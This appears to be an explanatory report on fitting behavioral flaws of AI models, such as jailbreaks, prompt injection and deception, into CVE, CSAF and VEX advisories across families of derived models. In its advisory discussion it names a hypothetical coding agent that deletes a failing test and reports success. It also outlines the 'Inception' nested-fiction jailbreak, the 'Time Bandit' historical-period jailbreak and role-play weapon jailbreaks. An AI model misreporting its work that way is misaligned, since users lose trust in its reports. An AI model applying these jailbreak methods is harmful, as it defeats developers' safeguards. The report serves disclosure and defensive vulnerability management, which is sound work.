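# Machine-readable advisories for behavioral flaws in foundation models and the models derived from them

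## Security advisories and families of models

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw in a product, how serious it is and what users can do about it. It may come from the product's maker or from someone else who has studied the product. Software companies have issued advisories for decades, and many now also publish them as structured data so that a program can work out which machines need attention. Developers of AI models have a similar need. A model may turn out to follow a class of trick prompts, or to mislead its users in certain situations, and by the time anyone notices, other people may have built hundreds of models from it. The formats available for announcing such flaws were designed around the ways software fails.

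### From bug report to scanner

On November 29, 2025, a researcher named Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages. An attacker could run code on a server that used certain React packages by sending it a malicious request, without logging in. Meta's security researchers confirmed the report the next day, a fix existed by December 1, and the React team released the fix and announced the flaw on December 3 (React, 2025). The flaw was rated 10.0, the highest severity score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

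Like most advisories, React's announcement listed the affected versions (19.0, 19.1.0, 19.1.1 and 19.2.0), the fixed versions (19.0.1, 19.1.2 and 19.2.1) and the action to take, which was to upgrade at once. React also said that apps whose React code never uses a server were not affected. Frameworks such as Next.js included the flawed packages, so their users needed patched releases of the frameworks as well. Other bodies then repeated the warning for their own readers. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025), written for the EU's institutions, came out a day later with a summary, technical details and a revision history starting at version 1.0.

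A company with thousands of applications cannot rely on someone reading all this. GitLab's *Advisory Database* therefore lists the versions affected by the same flaw as ranges: from 19.0.0 up to but not including 19.0.1, from 19.1.0 up to 19.1.2, and from 19.2.0 up to 19.2.1. A dependency scanner looks up each of a project's packages in the database and compares version numbers. If the project has version 19.1.1, which falls inside the second range, the scanner raises an alert with the version to install. Nobody has to understand the bug, because the match needs only a package name, a version number and a rule for ordering versions.

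### Identifiers, inventories and formats

The React flaw's public name is CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and a CVE ID gives vendors, scanners and journalists a shared name for the same vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a CNA as an organization authorized to assign these IDs and publish a record for each. Many CNAs are vendors that assign IDs to flaws in their own products. Others are open-source projects, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. Every CNA has to work within a published scope.

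An identifier is useful only to people who know what they are running, and a software bill of materials (SBOM) gives them an inventory of a product's components. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad, describes an SBOM as a nested list of ingredients, in which components have components of their own. Organizations can map that list to security advisories. The equivalent for AI systems is an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). CISA held as early as 2023 that models and their data belong in SBOMs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7's cybersecurity working group agreed on minimum contents for an AIBOM, which ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects to change as the technology does (*Software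 bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The guidance keeps familiar fields such as component identifiers and cryptographic hashes, and adds model lineage and the provenance of datasets, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a format for writing security advisories in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. The standards consortium OASIS Open ratified version 2.0 in 2022, and it became an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153, in May 2025, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework v2.0 Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2025). CISA already uses CSAF for advisories on industrial control systems and medical devices, according to its *Transforming Vulnerability Management*. A draft of the next version,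 OASIS Open's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026), defines a product as any deliverable with a name, including services. This definition is broad enough to include a model that users can reach only through its developer's servers.

VEX, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, handles a narrower job. A VEX statement gives one status, for one vulnerability, to one or more products. CSAF can carry such statements, and so can two other formats, CycloneDX and OpenVEX. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four statuses:

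- **Affected:** the vulnerability affects the product, and the author must add an action statement, which should describe how to remediate or mitigate it.
- **Not affected:** no action is necessary. The author should give one of five fixed justifications, and without one must explain the claim in free text, the impact statement.
- **Fixed:** the product contains a fix.
- **Under investigation:** nobody has reached a final answer yet, and readers should expect the status to change.

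The supplier of a web app that includes the flawed React package but never runs it on a server could declare the app "not affected" because the vulnerable code cannot execute. VEX has no default status, so if no statement covers a product, a reader cannot tell whether the product is affected or whether anyone has checked.

### How one model becomes many

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that it can serve as the basis for many uses. Training produces the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which determine how it responds to any input. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone make new models from the original. The original is called the base model, and the models made from it are called its descendants.

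Many models are derived from other models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One of their family trees begins with IBM's Granite 3.1. The base model had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantizations. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own, yet the tree contained 147 models over five generations, many of them made by developers outside IBM.

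A fine-tune is the simplest kind of descendant. Its maker starts with a complete copy of the base model's weights and continues training on new data, such as legal questions with good answers. This training may change any of the weights.

An adapter leaves the base weights unchanged and adds a small trained correction. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), for example, the adapter adds UV to a weight matrix W, where U and V are much thinner matrices. U starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the base. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 32, the size used in that experiment, U and V together hold about 1.6% as many numbers as W. The adapter's maker can publish the small file alone, for users to load with the base model, or add UV into W and publish a complete set of weights, whose files look like those of any other fine-tune.

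Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the models must all be fine-tuned versions of the same base, so a merged model has several parents and, usually, one grandparent.

Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16, for instance, cuts the size to roughly a quarter. The basic procedure only rounds the weights, with no new training. In practice people combine it with the other methods, and the order matters. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) contrasts two methods. QLoRA trains an adapter beside a base already rounded to 4 bits, while the other method adds the adapter to the weights first, rounds the sum and trains through the rounding. Someone could describe either result as a 4-bit fine-tune, though the two methods produce the final weights differently.

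All four methods start from the parent's weights, but distillation needs only the parent's outputs, so the weights can stay secret. A developer collects a teacher model's answers to many questions and trains a student model to reproduce them. The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and its starting weights may come from another company's base model, giving it one parent by weights and another by imitation.

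Whether a model inherits another model's weights or is distilled from it affects what an outsider can establish about its origin, because copied weights leave traces. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method for determining which of two related models descends from the other by comparing their weights, using other family members as reference points. When the experimenters rounded every model in three complete families to 8 bits, the method still identified all three base models and the correct direction of all 37 parent-child links. The method only works if the models' weights can be aligned, which rules out a student whose architecture differs from its teacher's. Studies of model families often leave out distillation. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), annotators counted a model as derived only if its developers started with another model's weights and then trained, quantized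 or merged them. That definition is too narrow for an advisory, because a student trained to imitate its teacher may also learn the teacher's flaw.

### What counts as a behavioral flaw

A behavioral flaw is a tendency of a model to act against its developer's stated policy or its users' reasonable expectations because of what it learned. A jailbreak exploits such a flaw with an input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a role-play might lead it to give working instructions for a weapon. Misaligned behavior needs no attacker, as when a coding agent given an ordinary task deletes a failing test and then reports success, against the user's wishes. A memory error in the program that runs the model is not a behavioral flaw, because it is a software bug that can be patched in the usual way.

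An advisory about a single prompt would be of little use, because an attacker can reword the prompt. The natural unit for an advisory is the flaw class, a set of inputs or situations that bring out the same flaw.

Neighboring fields use several other words for such problems. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a system for reporting AI flaws to developers and public databases. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts before building it, and they settled on four terms. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern a medical chatbot.

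| Term | Definition in *FLARE-AI* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system | The chatbot approves a higher dose if the user insists |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a safety engineer's term | A clinic gives patients the chatbot with no pharmacist checking its advice |
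| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a security professional's term, for software threats | Text hidden in an uploaded document makes the chatbot reveal patient records |
| Incident | A real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A patient takes the higher dose and falls ill |

"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms and requires neither malice nor harm. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same core definition and differ mainly in which profession uses them. The FLARE-AI form asks whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, then sorts the report by the answers, so reporters don't have to choose between the terms.

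Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw is also very close to one that software security already uses. The CVE Program describes a vulnerability partly as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy, and the CSAF draft from OASIS Open has similar wording. Longpre and colleagues' definition also covers safety and other undesirable effects. Much of the argument over whether a behavioral flaw belongs in the software system depends on this broader scope.

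### Four assumptions of software advisories

Even where the definitions fit, the advisory systems based on them are designed on the assumption that a flaw has a location, that it is either present or absent, that versions come in order, and that a patch removes the flaw.

The React flaw was in the code that decodes incoming requests, where a programmer could point to it. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria* quotes a definition of vulnerability that places the weakness in the "computational logic found in software and hardware components". Three of the five VEX justifications for "not affected" mention vulnerable code, and a fourth concerns a missing component. A model's tendency to give in to role-play arises from its weights acting together, so a supplier cannot show that a fine-tune lacks it by inspecting a file and must test the behavior instead.

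Tests of a model's behavior measure how often a flaw appears. Attackers who get ten attempts at prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into text that a model reads, succeed about 50% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. If the attempts were independent, each would have roughly a 7% chance of succeeding, so a single test would usually miss the flaw. A VEX statement allows only one status, so its writer has to choose the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the flawed behavior appears, at which "not affected" becomes "affected".

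The React team can cover every affected release with a few version ranges because the releases are numbered in order. In the Granite tree, two independent fine-tunes of the same parent have no order that bears on the flaw, and a new descendant may carry weights from before the developer's repair. VEX lets an author list a whole product family as affected, but CISA leaves it to other standards to define what belongs to a family.

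Upgrading React removed the original flaw. On December 11, React (2025) disclosed further flaws in the same packages, involving denial of service and exposed source code. The versions with the original fix (19.0.1, 19.1.2 and 19.2.1) were among those affected, so users had to upgrade again, but the first repair held. Retraining a model seldom removes a flaw so completely. It might reduce an attack's success rate from 40% to 2%, but a million attempts would still produce 20,000 successes. Repairing a base model also doesn't repair the models already derived from it. A web app can pull in a fixed library with one command, whereas a fine-tune contains its own altered copy of the old weights, which stays the same until someone retrains or replaces it. An adapter in a separate file is the closest equivalent to a software dependency, since its user can try loading it onto the repaired base. However,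 its maker trained it against the old weights, so nobody knows how the new combination behaves until someone tests it.

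## Deciding whether a behavioral flaw gets an advisory and an identifier

Publishing an advisory and getting a CVE ID are separate decisions. Anyone can publish an advisory, but only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign a CVE ID, and only to something that counts as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules. Security teams look flaws up by CVE ID, so an advisory without one is harder to find. Most behavioral flaws will not get a CVE ID, but an advisory may still be worth writing.

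### Three flaws under the CVE rules

The current CVE Program rules, in force since August 25, 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". This means an attacker can read data, change it, or stop a system from working. After a semicolon, the definition adds broader wording about conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of a security policy. The rules do not explain how the two parts relate, and a behavioral flaw may meet only one of them.

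Prompt injection that leaks data meets both. CVE-2024-3303, which appears in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab's enterprise edition. The summary lists the affected GitLab versions but no language model. Upgrading GitLab prevents this leak, but the underlying model may be just as likely as before to follow instructions in the text it reads, and other products may use the same model. A record from August 2026 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* is similar. A crafted prompt could get an Amazon toolkit for AI agents to run code without asking a human first, and the remedy is to upgrade the toolkit.

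A jailbreak that yields forbidden text is harder to count as a vulnerability. Suppose a role-play gets a chatbot to write instructions for a weapon. The attacker has seen nobody else's data and has changed nothing on the server. Under the rules, CNAs should not count behavior without a security impact as a vulnerability, and one example of such an impact is an increase in an attacker's access. The developer's ban on weapon instructions could be considered a security policy that the jailbreak violates, but another rule weakens that argument. CNAs also should not count the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Training a model to refuse is an imperfect technique. A class of flaws that can be exploited nearly every time would be better evidence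 that the training is "fundamentally ineffective" than a prompt that works one time in fifty.

A deceptive tendency may involve no attacker. The coding agent that deletes a failing test and reports success has damaged the integrity of its user's code, but nobody exploited anything. The policy half of the definition does not mention exploitation, so an agent that bypassed an access control unprompted might qualify, though a false progress report probably would not. A tendency that someone planted on purpose could qualify, because a CNA may treat a product modified to be malicious, for instance with a backdoor, as a vulnerability.

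Several rules favor assigning an ID in doubtful cases. A CNA must not base its decision only on the type of technology, and the rules list artificial intelligence among the examples. If a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should still assign the ID so that people can discuss the issue. A developer that called a jailbreak of its own model a vulnerability would therefore face little opposition.

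### Why some companies keep CVE IDs away from models

The fullest argument against CVE IDs for models is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which compares a model to a database. When an attacker extracts records through a badly written web form, the database has run every query as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed along raw input. By the same reasoning, a jailbroken model has done what its weights determine, and the application around it failed to control access or catch the hostile request, so any CVE ID should name that application.

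In doubtful cases, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is so specific to that model that a CVE ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack. The exception is a model whose training data someone poisoned to plant a backdoor. Its weights are a distinct file with a reproducible defect, and users can stop using that file.

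The comparison with a database has limits, because a web developer can fix a form permanently, while a filter in front of a model faces the same endless rewording that gets past the model's own training. In the case of the deceptive coding agent, there is no hostile input to filter. NVIDIA is right that a notice that only warns that language models can be jailbroken helps nobody, but a flaw class can be much more specific. If a certain kind of role-play succeeds 40% of the time against one release and 2% against the next, users of the older release learn about a specific weakness and which release to switch to.

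Red Hat accepts that a model can have a security vulnerability, and it rates such flaws in the models it provides on a four-point scale. A flaw is "critical" if attackers can easily use it to read, change or delete other users' data, or to act with another user's privileges, without that user doing anything. It is "low" if attackers could use it to poison the model through fine-tuning. Red Hat classes unexpected behavior as a safety issue, not a security vulnerability, if it falls outside the intended design in the model's documentation but doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Whether a flaw gets a rating can therefore depend more on its cause than on its effect. For example, Red Hat rates a weakness that lets an attacker poison a model into giving harmful answers, but not an accident in ordinary training that leads to the same answers.

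OpenAI (2025) is a CNA for its own products. Under its policy of November 20, jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses are out of scope, and people who find them should use other reporting channels. OpenAI also generally reserves no CVE IDs for flaws on its own servers, though it does for flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must act to fix. The second exclusion makes some sense because users cannot patch ChatGPT, but the CVE Program does not require it and has a tag for records that cover only hosted services. A jailbreak of a model that runs solely on OpenAI's servers falls under both exclusions.

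### The case for a public record

In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at Red Hat (2024) also separated safety from security, but they wanted public tracking of both. They complained that model makers had no common process for handling reports, fixed problems silently and discouraged the people who reported them. They proposed a neutral body to issue a number for each safety flaw, a CFE ("Common Flaws and Exposures"), much as CNAs issue CVE IDs.

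Under the proposal, a reporter first contacts the model's maker. If the maker accepts the report, it asks the neutral body for an identifier. If the maker refuses, the reporter can take the dispute to a panel. When the reporter's examples look unrepresentative, the panel can ask the maker for its own test data. This is useful because one bad answer is weak evidence of a behavioral flaw. Once a flaw is accepted, it goes into a public database, and the maker publishes a safety advisory that links to the entry.

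Sidhpurwala and colleagues measure behavior against the intended use and scope in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. One of their sample entries reads, in part, "This is an LLM with no protections". This approach is weak because the model's maker writes the card and could avoid an embarrassing report by excluding the topic in advance. Users' reasonable expectations also have to count, because otherwise the least careful makers would have the fewest recognized flaws.

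Sidhpurwala and colleagues also stretch confidentiality further than most, to include output that could cause widespread damage and contains information not generally available online. On this reading, a jailbreak is a security vulnerability if it extracts rare knowledge about weapons, but not if it extracts textbook chemistry. Few advisory writers could apply this test with confidence, since it depends on what an attacker could find elsewhere.

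A separate numbering scheme also has a drawback, because security teams already organize their work around CVE IDs. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* instead favors bringing new AI vulnerability standards into established frameworks such as the CVE Program.

The best reason for a public record is that repairing a model's published weights does not repair the models already derived from them. If the developer repairs the weights quietly, the makers of those derived models have no way of learning about the flaw. The CVE Program recognizes this kind of need in its rules, under which a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign it an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the CNA or the supplier must act or assess the risk.

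### The working group's draft

The CVE Program set up an AI working group in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran's *No CVE No Problem The Dangerous Blind Spot in AI Security*. The group concluded early on that prompt injection that only evades detection should generally not get a CVE ID, while prompt injection that exposes personal data can get one. But the group also surveyed its members on when they would assign CVE IDs, using specific cases, and the CVE Board (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results" in January 2025.

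By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release products containing AI, covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Members had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

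The draft did not become a section of the rules. The August 2026 revision mentions AI only in the ban on basing decisions on the type of technology. It also clarifies the rule about bypassing imperfect detection, which is the rule most likely to exclude a jailbreak. The CVE Program's recent *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* covers vulnerabilities that AI companies find by using their models, not flaws in the models' own behavior. An advisory author should check for a final playbook before relying on the draft. Without one, each CNA applies the general rules by its own judgment.

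### What vendors accept

In practice the vendor often makes that judgment, because the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an ID. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines to assign an ID or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the flaw is not yet public, a reporter who disagrees with the vendor must start a dispute. After a valid dispute, MITRE, a CNA of last resort, can assign an ID even if the vendor refused. MITRE describes this as common where vendors have a "bug bar", a level of risk below which they assign no ID.

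The CVE Board (2026) discussed one such dispute in January. The vendor did not at first consider the reported issue a vulnerability, and the CNA that had taken up the researcher's case eventually published the record itself. Board members also clarified that the 72-hour limit for assigning an ID starts only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, so a dispute over whether one exists can last much longer. An appeal over a plain jailbreak would probably fail for lack of a security impact.

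Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined which vulnerability reports AI vendors are willing to accept. They took 264 companies from the market researcher Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, then searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files where sites list their security contacts. They found no channel for reporting a vulnerability at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI issues in their policies. The researchers sorted the relevant passages by theme, and two of them independently coded the same 100 passages with close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

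They also counted how often policies explicitly put each type of problem in or out of scope:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and most companies mentioned none of these problems, but acceptance falls as the problem moves from stolen data toward the content of the model's answers. Some vendors exclude behavioral reports from their rewards but accept them through another channel.

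The vendors' reasons are mostly reasons not to pay a bounty. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that testers cannot reproduce consistently. Seven vendors described the behavior as expected, and eight wanted more demonstrable impact. A company may reasonably decline to pay for another rewording of a known jailbreak, but these reasons don't determine whether its users need a warning. Under the CVE rules, CNAs are to assign IDs whether or not a fix exists, and the maker of a fine-tune may need the warning most when the base model's developer has no fix.

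Few AI flaws of any kind reach the CVE list. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025, using some AI agents to propose labels and others to criticize them. About 1.57% of the entries, or some 2,000, involved AI. Two thirds of those were conventional bugs in the software used to build and run AI systems. The rest, roughly 670 entries or 0.52% of the whole list, involved attacks aimed at AI itself, and such disclosures increased from 2024. These figures don't measure how common behavioral flaws are, because CNAs leave most of them out on principle. Even an entry in the 0.52% may describe an application, as the GitLab record does.

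### A notice without a CVE ID

An outside body can publish an advisory when the vendor won't. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to vendors, did so in 2023 for a flaw that Demeng Chen had found in ChatGPT. A user could get around the model's restrictions by wording a request in a certain way, and obtain text about the people or things in a picture. OpenAI replied that this type of flaw was outside its bug bounty program and that it would pass the report to the appropriate team. A day later, the Zero Day Initiative told OpenAI that it would publish. Its advisory, *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), came out on December 13 with the number ZDI-23-1772 and lists no CVE ID.

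Anyone can use the identifier ZDI-23-1772 to refer to the same flaw, without OpenAI's agreement. The advisory's content is less useful. It lists the affected product as ChatGPT and places the flaw in the interface to its "ChatGPT-Vision Data model", but it gives no version, date range or success rate, so readers can't check whether the flaw is still there. The only mitigation it offers is to restrict interaction with the application, which for most users means using ChatGPT less.

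The form also fits the flaw badly. The advisory attributes the flaw to a lack of proper validation of the user's text, although no simple check separates acceptable wordings from unacceptable ones. Its severity score of 6.5 out of 10 is based on a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability, which is debatable for a description of a picture that the user may have supplied. The Zero Day Initiative had to describe a behavior in fields designed for software bugs, and anyone who publishes a similar notice will have the same difficulty.

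### Whether to publish, and under which identifier

An author can decide by first working out who would have to act on the advisory, then whether they can do so, and only then which identifier to use.

If a developer finds a jailbreak in a model that runs only on its own servers and fixes it the same afternoon, nobody else has to act, and a line in the release notes is enough. A release note is not enough if some customers have pinned their applications to an older version, or made decisions based on the model's answers while the flaw was present. When the weights are published, other people nearly always have to act, including the makers of derived models, whom the developer may not know.

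People who use or build on the model need an action they can take, such as switching to a later release, withdrawing an agent's permission to delete files, putting a filter in front of the model or testing their own fine-tune for the flaw. An advisory without such a step mostly informs attackers. If the only step is to stop using the model, the advisory's author should say so plainly, and the flaw should be serious enough to justify that. The author also needs reasonable evidence that the flaw is a tendency and not one odd answer.

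The table applies this to some invented cases.

| Flaw | Who must act | What they can do | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection makes an office assistant leak files | Companies that run the assistant | Install the fixed version | CVE ID from the assistant's vendor |
| A role-play jailbreak works on a model with published weights | Makers and users of its descendants | Test their copies, add a filter, rebuild from a repaired base | The publisher's own, unless a CNA assigns a CVE ID |
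| The same jailbreak works on a hosted model, now repaired for everyone | Nobody outside the developer | Nothing | None |
| A hosted coding agent hides failed tests | Teams that use the agent | Protect the test files, review its changes | The publisher's own |
| Someone has planted a backdoor in published weights | Everyone who uses or has built on the file | Stop using the file | CVE ID on request, the publisher's own until then |

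A flaw without a CVE ID can still appear in machine-readable notices, because VEX lets publishers create their own identifiers. A practical identifier combines the publisher's name, the year and a serial number, as ZDI-23-1772 does with the name and year abbreviated. Bodies such as CERT/CC and AVID, which have published notes or records on AI flaws, may supply a better-known number. If a CNA later assigns a CVE ID, the publisher should add it and keep the old identifier, which other people's notices may already use.

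An invented identifier must never look like a real CVE ID. The CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900- for examples and tests, and nobody in the program may treat an ID with that prefix as live. The prefix suits a training exercise or a sample file, but a real advisory that used it would look like a test.

The author also has to decide how many identifiers a family of models needs. CNAs must assign a single CVE ID when several products are vulnerable because they share the same code, and should assign different ones when the products don't share it or when it is unclear whether they do. Model weights have no exact counterpart to shared code, but quantized copies and fine-tunes start from the base model's weights, so it is reasonable to treat them as sharing the flaw. Giving each model its own identifier could mean 147 identifiers for a family the size of Granite 3.1's. A distilled student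 may have none of its teacher's weights, so a strict reading of the CVE rules would give it its own identifier. If the author is free to choose, one identifier per flaw class is more useful, because the student's users can then find the teacher's advisory by searching for the same identifier.

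## Fitting a behavioral flaw into CSAF, VEX and other formats

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organization that coordinates between people who find flaws and the vendors who must fix them, published a note on two jailbreaks. It released the note as a web page for people and a CSAF file for programs, and the two versions differ on which chatbots are affected.

CERT/CC published the web page *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) as VU#667211. In the first jailbreak, which its reporter named "Inception", the attacker asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then sets up a second scenario inside it where the model acts as though it had no safety rules. In the second, the attacker asks the model how it should not reply to a request, then alternates between ordinary and illicit questions. Almost the same wording worked on every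 service. The page lists eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. All except Meta AI are also listed for the second jailbreak.

### Reading the file as a program would

To determine which products are affected, a program reads two parts of the advisory and skips the prose. The product tree lists the products and gives each an ID. Under each vulnerability, the `product_status` field sorts those IDs into lists such as `known_affected` and `known_not_affected`.

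The product tree in CERT/CC's file has a single entry, "DeepSeek Products", which is listed as `known_not_affected` for Inception. The second jailbreak has no product status. A company that used all eight chatbots and loaded this file into its asset-management software would get no alert about any of them, and the software would record DeepSeek as unaffected by Inception.

CERT/CC notified seven vendors between March 6 and April 8. Six of them sent no statement, so the vendor table on the web page lists their status as "Unknown" for both flaws. (Microsoft, which makes Copilot, is missing from the table.) According to a note in the file, CERT/CC supports only two statuses, affected and not affected. The file therefore omits the six "Unknown" vendors and lists only DeepSeek.

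In its reply, DeepSeek disputed what kind of problem this was, but not whether the jailbreak worked. It had concluded that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reporter's example were hallucinations, not leaked data, so it considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability. It also promised to keep improving the model's protections. The file lists only DeepSeek as unaffected, although no other vendor discussed the jailbreak on the record. It includes DeepSeek's reply, but as free text attached to the whole document, so a program cannot connect the reply with the status it contradicts.

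CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) has a similar problem. The page reports that OpenAI has mitigated the flaw and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, but its vendor table lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and records no statement. The note, VU#733789, was published on January 30, 2025 and describes a jailbreak called "Time Bandit", in which the attacker starts a conversation about a historical period and gradually moves to illicit topics without leaving that period. CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak several times. ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies but then answered it.

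The CSAF file for Time Bandit has an empty product tree and no status for either of its two entries, one for direct prompts and one for ChatGPT's search function. The tree was still empty when CERT/CC reissued the file on July 27, 2026. A reader would see ChatGPT-4o in the file's title and text, but a program that matches products would find nothing.

In an older note, from March 2020, CERT/CC warned that an attacker can fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, by making small changes to their input. CERT/CC called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and did not notify or list any vendors, because the warning did not concern any particular product. The note's severity table gives a CVSS base score of 0, with a dash in place of every component. A person can guess that nobody scored the flaw, but software that sorts by severity would put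 it last.

An advisory about every neural network can only be prose. But the two jailbreak notes name specific services, which CERT/CC could have listed even in CSAF 2.0. Under that format, a publisher does not need a vendor's consent to list a product as affected. CERT/CC names eight services in its text as affected by Inception, so it could have put all eight under `known_affected` and identified itself as the publisher making that claim.

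### The document section and the choice of profile

A CSAF file has three main sections, called document, product tree and vulnerabilities. The 2.1 draft from OASIS Open describes each field in detail, and most of the fields discussed below also exist in 2.0.

The document section identifies the notice and its publisher, and it suits behavioral flaws well. Publishers categorize themselves as "vendors" if they develop or maintain the product, which would include the maker of a fine-tune. A research group that found the flaw is a "discoverer", and CERT/CC is a "coordinator". The publisher also gives a web address it controls, which combines with the document's tracking ID to identify the notice uniquely worldwide. Each flaw needs its own identifier in the vulnerabilities section, because one notice can cover several flaws.

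A distribution label sets who may see the file, from CLEAR for everyone to RED for the most restricted sharing. The label is useful for jailbreaks because a prompt that lets the maker of a fine-tune test for the flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. A publisher can send a version with working prompts to a closed group and release another version without the prompts. Under the draft, the two versions need different document IDs, usually made by adding the group's ID before the original ID.

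Another field gives the overall severity of everything in the notice. The publisher defines the scale, so a developer that already rates jailbreaks by the harm they could enable can use those ratings.

The most important field in this section is `category`, because it selects a profile, which is a set of fields that the file must contain. Four profiles could carry a behavioral flaw:

| Profile | What the file must contain in the 2.1 draft | Suitability for a behavioral flaw |
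|---|---|---|
| CSAF Base | Title, publisher, dates and other data about the document | Poor, because it need not list any product or flaw |
| Informational Advisory | A descriptive note and a link to more information, with no vulnerabilities section | Limited to general warnings |
| Security Advisory | Products, flaws, a note on each flaw and at least one affected product for each | Good for the first notice |
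| VEX | An identifier for each flaw, a status for at least one product, a reason for each "not affected" and an action for each "affected" | Good for later statements about descendants |

Both jailbreak files have the category "CERT/CC Vulnerability Note". Under the draft's rules, a validator checks a file with an unrecognized category only against the Base profile, which does not require a product tree. If CERT/CC had chosen the Security Advisory profile, a validator would have reported that both flaws in the Time Bandit file and the second flaw in the other file had no product status. This is a good reason to choose a stricter profile even when it means more work.

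A developer that doesn't consider a jailbreak a vulnerability might prefer the Informational Advisory profile, which is for problems such as misconfigurations. But this profile forbids the vulnerabilities section, where a flaw's identifier, statuses and remedies go. Readers must also assume that every product in the product tree is affected, so the developer could not list a repaired release, or a descendant that passed its tests, without marking it as affected. The profile could work for general advice, such as a warning not to give coding agents permission to delete files. For a specific flaw class, the Security Advisory profile is the better choice, and the notes can explain that the developer classes the flaw as a safety issue.

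### The product tree

The CSAF product tree was designed for companies that sell products in numbered versions. OASIS Open recommends three levels: vendor, product name and version. Hosted services and a developer's own releases both fit this structure easily.

Derived models are harder to place because the tree sorts products by who made them, not by what they came from. Suppose a developer called Northfield publishes a model and a hospital fine-tunes it. The hospital's model goes in a separate branch under the hospital's name, and nothing in either branch connects the two models. The tree has a "product family" level, but a family inside Northfield's branch cannot include the hospital's model. Merged models would be a problem even if the tree followed descent, because they have more than one parent and a tree entry can have only one.

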